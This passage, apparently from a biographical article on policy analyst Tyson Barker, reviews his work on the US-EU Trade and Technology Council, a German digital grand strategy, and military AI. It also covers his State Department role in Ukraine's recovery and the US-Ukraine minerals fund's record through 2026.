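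Barker and Willems disagreed about whether the council should handle such disputes. Willems wanted to make them one of its main tasks, while Barker preferred to settle them in separate talks alongside the council so that one quarrel could not stop its other work. He had a good precedent in the Transatlantic Economic Council of 2007, which, by his account, broke down within two years over American demands to sell poultry washed in chlorine. His approach probably helped the council keep meeting, but left it with little to offer on the questions that mattered most to companies. Willems acknowledged that his own approach would probably have required Congress to change the tax credits, which the officials on the council could not promise.

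Later meetings added some practical results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the two sides set up an early-warning system for semiconductor shortages and used it after China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. They also agreed to tell each other about their chip subsidies. These measures correspond to the lowest of the three levels Barker had described. In 2022 he expected a €17 billion Intel factory in Magdeburg to be the high point of a more ambitious transatlantic chip industry, but Intel dropped the project in July 2025.

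The council met for the sixth and last time in April 2024. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), predicted that the new US administration would stop attending rather than formally abolish the council. By 2026 the European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* described the format as "no longer active" and gave September 30 as the closing date for the council's online forum.

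The council could move faster than a treaty because no legislature had to ratify its decisions, but Barker warned in his 2023 assessment that such arrangements might not survive a change of leadership. His call for more involvement by parliaments would have addressed only part of this problem.

The disputes that the council avoided have continued without it. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a trade deal with the US by 440 votes to 151, but Stan noted in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026) that the deal left open whether the EU's platform laws would survive American pressure. Scott found in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) that the two sides were still moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety while trust between them collapsed, especially after the White House tried to annex Greenland. Common policies were therefore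 not enough to sustain the partnership Barker wanted. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026), Echikson and Bologa saw possible new partners for Europe in the Congress that Democrats won that November.

### A German Digital Grand Strategy

Barker was also pressing Germany, whose support the council needed, to treat technology as foreign policy. *A German Digital Grand Strategy*, published in November 2022, drew on a year of work with 38 experts from politics, business, research and civic groups. The German government had adopted its first joint digital strategy three months earlier. Barker and Hagebölling welcomed it but found it too domestic. It concentrated on federalism, bureaucracy, broadband and education, mentioned China once in 52 pages, and had no budget.

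They argued that Germany's step-by-step approach had opened four gaps with its competitors:

| Gap | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|
| Data | 77.1% of smaller companies in a 2018 survey were ambivalent about sharing data |
| Adoption | Germany ranked 20th of 27 EU countries in cloud use; 6% of its mid-sized companies had AI strategies |
| Investment and commercialization | Europe attracted 12% of private AI funding, against 40% for the US; it led in patents in two of ten key technologies |
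| Cybersecurity | Theft of company secrets, ransomware attacks on hospitals and towns, and interference in the 2021 election |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The data-sharing survey covered only 111 companies, and the report also cites a 2019 study in which more than four-fifths of German companies used cloud computing, which makes the low ranking harder to interpret. The investment gap is better documented. Germany already spent 3.13 percent of its economic output on research and development, but its young companies had to look abroad for money as they grew, so foreigners tended to own more of the successful ones. American or Asian investors took part in 95 percent of Europe's late-stage funding rounds above $250 million.

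Barker and Hagebölling also blamed the way the government divided the work. The economics ministry handled competition and export controls, the digital ministry telecommunications, the interior ministry cybersecurity, and the research ministry much of the science funding. The coalition had also moved coordination out of the chancellery, the office best placed to force a decision.

The report makes 48 recommendations. Its starting point is that Germany should base digital sovereignty on open markets and clear rules, and should not seek a "third way" at equal distance from Washington and Beijing. From there the main proposals are practical:

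- an action plan joining digital policy to foreign and security policy, with an ambassador of state-secretary rank to carry it out;
- a fund combining the government's €10 billion Future Fund with institutional investors' money, as the beginning of a German sovereign wealth fund;
- a check on how proposed German and EU digital laws would affect other countries, including whether they might help authoritarian governments;
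- closer cooperation between civilian and military research, including a more flexible use of the "civil clauses" with which more than 70 universities and colleges limit themselves to non-military work.

Barker and Hagebölling's diagnosis is more persuasive than their recommendations. They complained that too many institutions shared responsibility, but then proposed more, including a technology council, a parliamentary working group, a foundation and an international control committee. The summary gives no order of priority for the proposals, which a government short of money would have needed.

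Germany has since moved in the report's direction on several points, though there is no evidence that the report was the cause. In February 2024 the cabinet adopted a strategy for international digital policy, which covered part of the proposed action plan. In May 2025 a new government created a separate ministry for digital affairs and state modernization, which Barker and Hagebölling had considered possible. Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024, going further than they had asked.

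The broader outlook changed more slowly. In *Decisive but Forgotten*, published eight months after the report, Rühlig and Fägersten (2023) still called digital technology a "largely overlooked dimension" of the *Zeitenwende*, the turning point in security policy that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had announced after Russia's invasion. Tim Rühlig had worked in Barker's program, so the assessment was not independent of it.

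### Military AI and its limits

The report's last chapter, which DGAP also published separately as *Ethical and Operational* (2022), covers new technologies in the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Hagebölling and Barker argued that militaries once invented technologies that civilians later adopted, such as the internet, but that militaries were now adopting civilian technologies. AI, quantum computing and fast mobile networks came mainly from civilian research, which Germany kept apart from defense.

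The Bundeswehr was already using some AI. Its space command had two machine-learning applications that helped it monitor events in orbit. A simulation called GhostPlay included legal and ethical consequences in its model of combat. Larger plans depended on joint European weapons, above all the Future Combat Air System, a fighter project with France and Spain. It would link aircraft and drones through shared data. The partners did not expect it to enter service until the 2040s, and by July 2025 its future was in doubt, according to DGAP (2025).

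Scholz's government had created a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces. About 0.4 percent of it, €422 million, went directly to research on the new technologies, specifically AI. Hagebölling and Barker wanted at least 2 percent, or €2 billion, for disruptive defense technology, though by their own account the fund barely covered the Bundeswehr's basic needs.

They took the ethical objections seriously in places. AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and might encourage risk-taking if defenses developed more slowly than attacks. Commanders might also have to respond before they knew who had attacked or whether the aim was spying or sabotage. But their main complaint was that German debates were too far removed from real operations. Germany had argued for almost a decade about arming its Heron drones before agreeing to do so in April 2022, and the debate had often confused uncrewed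 aircraft with autonomous weapons.

Hagebölling and Barker suggested improving the debate with workshops in which politicians or citizens would face likely situations, such as an attack by a swarm of drones too fast for people to respond to. Participants would discuss how much autonomy a machine should have, for what purposes, and how it should select targets. Hagebölling and Barker also wanted Germany to develop common ethical principles with its allies, along the lines of NATO's AI strategy.

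This approach makes the choices concrete, but it gives more weight to operational need. A scenario in which humans are too slow gives participants the strongest reason to let a machine decide, while one involving mistaken identity would push them to leave the decision to a human. Hagebölling and Barker noted that Germany ruled out fully autonomous drones and supported an international ban on them. They did not ask the government to abandon that position, but they also did not name a decision that must always remain with a human.

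### Departure from DGAP

Barker left DGAP in late 2022 or, more likely, early 2023. He was still speaking as its head of technology in a podcast on the council's third meeting, held on December 5, 2022. His critical assessment of the council cites a newspaper article from February 27, 2023. He probably finished the assessment before returning to government, because a serving US official could hardly have criticized American subsidies and chip controls so openly. By May 10, 2023, he was working at the State Department.

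## Return to the State Department, Ukraine's recovery and later roles

Barker wrote about the war in Ukraine before he worked on it in government. His commentary *The Berlin elite's Ukraine dilemma* (Barker, 2022) appeared in the *New Statesman*, a British magazine, on April 22, 2022, and DGAP republished it three days later. In it, Barker argued that Scholz was already retreating from the *Zeitenwende* he had announced less than two months earlier.

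Barker was responding to Kyiv's refusal of a visit from Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. As foreign minister, Steinmeier had proposed elections in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, without settling whether Russian forces would leave before or after the vote. Barker wrote that Moscow would have controlled the result if the vote had come first. The refusal led to little reflection in Berlin. Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats criticized Ukraine instead, which Barker thought helped those who wanted to delay sending heavy weapons.

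He traced the reaction to *Wandel durch Handel*, "change through trade", the belief that commerce would gradually improve authoritarian states. It had allowed the Social Democrats to feel they were doing good while German industry made money. Barker also rejected Scholz's argument that Germany could not act alone on heavy weapons, pointing out that the US, Britain, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had already promised some.

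According to Barker, German governments change course rarely but suddenly. An outside shock lets a chancellor act quickly and with little debate, before public opinion turns, and the political establishment finds the strategic reasons afterward. Reunification and the decision to give up nuclear power had followed this pattern, and both had lasted. He doubted that the *Zeitenwende* would last, because the 2022 defense budget of €50.1 billion was flat as a share of the economy, and the €100 billion special fund would run out by 2025 if it had to cover the gap between the regular budget and NATO's target of 2 percent of economic output. He wanted Germany to write that target into its constitution.

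Barker was right to expect delays, as Germany agreed to send Leopard 2 battle tanks only in January 2023. But it approved Gepard anti-aircraft tanks four days after his article appeared and later became one of Ukraine's main arms suppliers, so its return to old habits was only partial. In the article, Barker also attributes German hesitation almost entirely to party interest and hardly considers the fear of a wider war with Russia, which Scholz gave as a reason that same week.

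### Back in the European bureau

In 2023 Barker returned to the bureau as a senior advisor. On May 10 he spoke in an online discussion between officials and experts, hosted by ITIF and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington think tank. ITIF's *Assessing the State of Transatlantic Tech-Trade Relations* (2023) describes the event. Barker and the other guest, Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, discussed the coming meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, American green subsidies and European digital sovereignty. Barker had criticized both sides on these subjects while at DGAP, but he now spoke for the American side. The organizers' announcements list the topics but don't report his answers.

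### The special representative's office

On September 14, 2023, President Joe Biden appointed Penny Pritzker, an investor and former commerce secretary, as the first US special representative for Ukraine's economic recovery. In *Statement from President Joe Biden Announcing the New U.S. Special Representative* (Biden, 2023), he asked her to attract public and private investment, help reopen export markets, coordinate with other donors and support Ukrainian economic reforms.

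Thomas Kleine-Brockhoff of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, welcomed Pritzker's appointment but found parts of the announcement odd. The State Department wanted her to align the donors' coordination platform with Ukraine's needs, although the United States already helped to lead that platform. In *The US Gets a Special Representative for Ukraine's Economic Recovery*, he added that Washington had itself been "elusive" in coordinating donors.

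The fullest account of the office is a 2024 study for CEPA by Jason Bruder, a former Senate staff member. Pritzker had about a dozen staff at the State Department and no agency of her own. She had to persuade other agencies to work on the same projects: the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the aid agency USAID and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which finances and insures private investment abroad. She gave priority to projects that would raise Ukraine's tax revenue, so the government could pay more of its own costs.

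Much of the work was about making Ukraine less risky for companies. Pritzker's office worked with the DFC, the Ukrainian government and private insurers on war-risk insurance for investors and Black Sea shipping, and she took two groups of American chief executives to the country. She also pressed allies for air defenses, because few companies will build factories where missiles may hit them. Bruder thought the trips had produced real progress but noted that most foreign investment since 2022 had come from companies already in Ukraine.

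A 2022 law required Senate approval for special representatives nominated by the president. With Republican opposition to Ukraine aid growing, the administration did not seek that approval and gave Pritzker a temporary one-year appointment. *Statement from President Biden Thanking U.S. Special Representative for Ukraine's Economic Recovery* (Biden, 2024) marked Pritzker's departure on August 6. Richard Verma, the deputy secretary of state for management and resources, took over. Verma had been ambassador to India and a senior lawyer at Mastercard, according to The Hill's *Penny Pritzker exits at pivotal moment for Ukraine's recovery*. But he already had one of the department's largest management jobs, and Bruder argued that the role needed a full-time holder with more staff and a multi-year term.

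Barker's part in this is much harder to establish. The Atlantic Council lists deputy special representative as his last State Department post but does not say when he took it or what his duties were. The office was so small that a deputy would probably have worked on most of its main projects. But Bruder found it difficult, even when assessing Pritzker, to separate the office's achievements from those of other agencies, and Barker's biographies do not credit him with any specific achievement there. A data aggregator lists him as the office's first chief of staff, but his biographies do not support this. He had left the government by May 2025.

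### The minerals agreement

That month, Barker and Mustafa Nayyem, who had headed Ukraine's state reconstruction agency until 2024, responded to the policy that had replaced the Biden administration's approach. On April 30, 2025, the United States and Ukraine had signed an agreement on minerals, energy and infrastructure that created the joint Reconstruction Investment Fund. Ukraine's parliament approved it on May 8 with 338 votes. *Charting a Path Forward for the U.S.-Ukraine Minerals Deal* (Barker and Nayyem, 2025) appeared on May 23 in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security.

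Barker and Nayyem welcomed the agreement mainly because it gave Donald Trump's administration a financial interest in Ukraine's survival. They wrote that no earlier policy had tied the administration so closely to Ukraine and its allies. In the agreement, Washington acknowledged Russia's full-scale invasion and accepted that Ukraine needed a clear path into the EU. The agreement also barred companies and states that had supplied Russia's war effort from profiting from the fund's reconstruction work. Barker and Nayyem approved of treating profit as a way to attract investors rather than as repayment for past American aid.

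Their support came with conditions. Decisions about important assets had to remain under Ukrainian leadership and within Ukraine's constitution, and the fund had to fit the country's path to EU membership. They asked for independent oversight, regular audits and public reporting to keep oligarchs from gaining too much influence.

They then recommended five things to the Trump administration:

- provide more air defense, intelligence and weapons, some of it as the American contribution to the fund, while Europeans carried most of the burden;
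- make the DFC the center of economic cooperation with Ukraine in place of USAID, which the administration was dismantling;
- use exports of minerals and energy to drive the rebuilding of infrastructure, with projects ready for investors before the fighting ended;
- finance joint production between American defense companies and Ukrainian makers of drones and other new weapons;
- put more economic pressure on Russia, for which they cited a Senate bill threatening 500 percent tariffs on countries that evaded energy sanctions.

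The DFC proposal was the most detailed. Barker and Nayyem wanted Congress to write Ukraine's recovery into the agency's mandate and give it more money, a permanent managing director in Kyiv, and wider powers to guarantee American investments and buy shares in Ukrainian companies. They wanted to prepare projects early because Europe had waited three years after 1945 for the Marshall Plan, and they did not want Ukraine to lose a similar period.

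Their case for defense production was less careful. They cited an estimate that the US and its allies could gain between $778.7 billion and $1.66 trillion in research and development from Ukraine's battlefield experience. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, and they did not explain the calculation.

### The case against the agreement

Jiayi Zhou and Artem Gergun made the opposing case in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They accepted that an American stake might attract capital and mildly deter Russia, and noted that Ukraine had first proposed such a partnership. But they argued that the agreement overrode Ukrainian law without offering a formal security guarantee, and that Washington had made it a condition of continued support. They expected the United States to be the fund's majority shareholder and to favor oil and gas over the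 renewable energy in Ukraine's own recovery plans. Ukraine could end up exporting raw materials while others earned more from processing them, and it would bear the environmental damage.

Zhou and Gergun also doubted that there was much money to share. The Ukrainian state earned only about $1.5 billion in 2023 from the sectors the agreement covers, mostly from natural gas. Barker and Nayyem had stressed the country's wealth in titanium, graphite and lithium, but a deposit counts as a reserve only if a company can mine it at a profit. Ukraine had no proven reserves of rare earths, and Russia occupied two of its four lithium deposits. CSIS's *Six Months Since the U.S.-Ukraine Minerals Deal Was Signed* was more hopeful about the fund but confirmed that the geological data were 30 to 60 years old and gave little idea of which deposits would be profitable to mine today.

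The main disagreement is over whether an economic stake makes a government defend a country. Zhou and Gergun pointed out that close trade with Ukraine had not stopped Russia from invading. Barker had mocked a similar faith in commerce in his German commentary, but Germany had hoped that trade would restrain the aggressor, while the minerals agreement he welcomed in 2025 gives an ally something to protect. His and Nayyem's first and last recommendations, more weapons for Ukraine and more pressure on Russia, also address the gap that Zhou and Gergun criticized. If the administration ignored those two recommendations, the case for the agreement would be much weaker.

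### The fund's record to late 2026

The fund's terms address some of the worry about American control. The two governments have equal powers and contribute equally, according to *DFC Announces Launch of the U.S.–Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund*. Ukraine contributes half of its state revenue from new mining licenses and new royalties, and the United States contributes cash or counts new military aid as its share. The two sides do not divide profits for the first ten years. Even with equal votes, Ukraine is in a weak position if it disagrees with the United States, because it needs American weapons.

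Because only new licenses count, the fund could not expect much Ukrainian mining revenue at first. The board first met on September 3, 2025, and the DFC announced $75 million in starting capital two weeks later, according to NE Global's *Washington kickstarts the U.S*. Ukraine matched it, for a total of $150 million. The fund then hired the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as its investment adviser and aimed to invest in three projects by the end of 2026, according to the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine.

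It met that goal. Its first investment, in March 2026, was in Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that makes radio and control systems for drones. *US-Ukraine Fund Approves Energy and Critical Minerals Investments* (2026) describes a larger group of projects that the board approved on October 2. They included local heat and power plants and a loan for battery storage that the energy company DTEK had already put into operation at six sites. The batteries can supply about 600,000 homes for two hours. The fund's first minerals deal, worth about $30 million, was with the Ukrainian company BGV Group for early-stage projects in rare earths, uranium, beryllium and zirconium.

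All the fund's projects came to about $70 million, according to The Straits Times' *US-Ukraine investment fund seals first critical minerals deal* (2026), and a senior DFC official said the fund was looking for more capital. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reported in *URIF схвалив пакет інвестицій на понад $60 млн* (2026) that the October projects might attract up to $1 billion from other investors. By comparison, CSIS put the damage to Ukraine's transport network alone at $38.5 billion.

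Minerals account for less than half of the fund's investments so far, and the BGV projects are at too early a stage to show whether Ukraine will process the minerals it mines. The energy projects may have to come first, since CSIS considered a working power grid a condition for large-scale mining.

Barker and Nayyem's recommendations on the DFC have fared best. In December 2025, Congress renewed the agency until 2031 and raised the limit on its total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does the Development Finance Corporation Reauthorization Mean for Energy?*. Congress also authorized a $5 billion account for buying shares in companies. The Center for Global Development explained that budget rules had previously treated every such purchase as an immediate, total loss, and that Congress would still have to fund the new account. With its board's approval,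 the DFC can now create and manage investment funds for national security purposes, according to DFRLab's *DFC reauthorization is here* (2026). These powers are general and do not include the special commitment to Ukraine that Barker and Nayyem wanted.

In June 2026 the DFC also agreed with the World Bank Group's guarantee agency, MIGA, to insure the fund's investments against political risk, the ministry reported in *URIF Holds Fourth Board Meeting at Ukraine Recovery Conference* (2026). This continues the work on war-risk insurance that Pritzker's office began. The investment in Sine Engineering fits the recommendation on defense, although Barker and Nayyem had also wanted joint production with American companies.

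American military support has been modest by comparison. The same December law included $400 million for Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *Trump signs into law defense budget act providing $400M for Ukraine*. Congress had approved far more in a single package in 2024. The US share of the fund's starting capital came from the DFC, not from weapons.

The fund's choice of partners makes Barker and Nayyem's safeguards, including independent audits and public reporting, especially important. BGV's founder, Hennadii Butkevych, is a billionaire who co-owns Ukraine's largest supermarket chain, and DTEK belongs to Rinat Akhmetov, long the country's richest man. Neither investment is evidence of improper influence, and few other Ukrainian companies could take on projects of this size.

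The fund has received 282 applications from more than 15 countries, according to Yulia Svyrydenko in h.ua's *Свириденко очолила делегацію уряду в інвестиційному фонді відбудови* (2026). Svyrydenko signed the agreement for Ukraine and later became prime minister. She lost that post in July 2026, and on October 23 the new government made her its representative in the fund.

### Affiliations since 2025

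Barker was already a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center when the *Lawfare* article appeared in May 2025. His *Lawfare* biography described his work at the center as focused on Ukraine's reconstruction and economy. By May 2026, his Atlantic Council profile listed his subjects as US-EU relations, economic statecraft and technology policy, a return to his prewar interests.

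He was also a senior associate fellow at DGAP, this time in its center for Eastern Europe, Russia and Central Asia. DGAP gives no dates for the fellowship, but its profile of him, last updated in September 2026, describes it in the past tense.

By June 2026, Barker was working at Christ & Company, his most recent known job. The Atlantic Council's profile does not list it, perhaps because he had only recently joined the firm.
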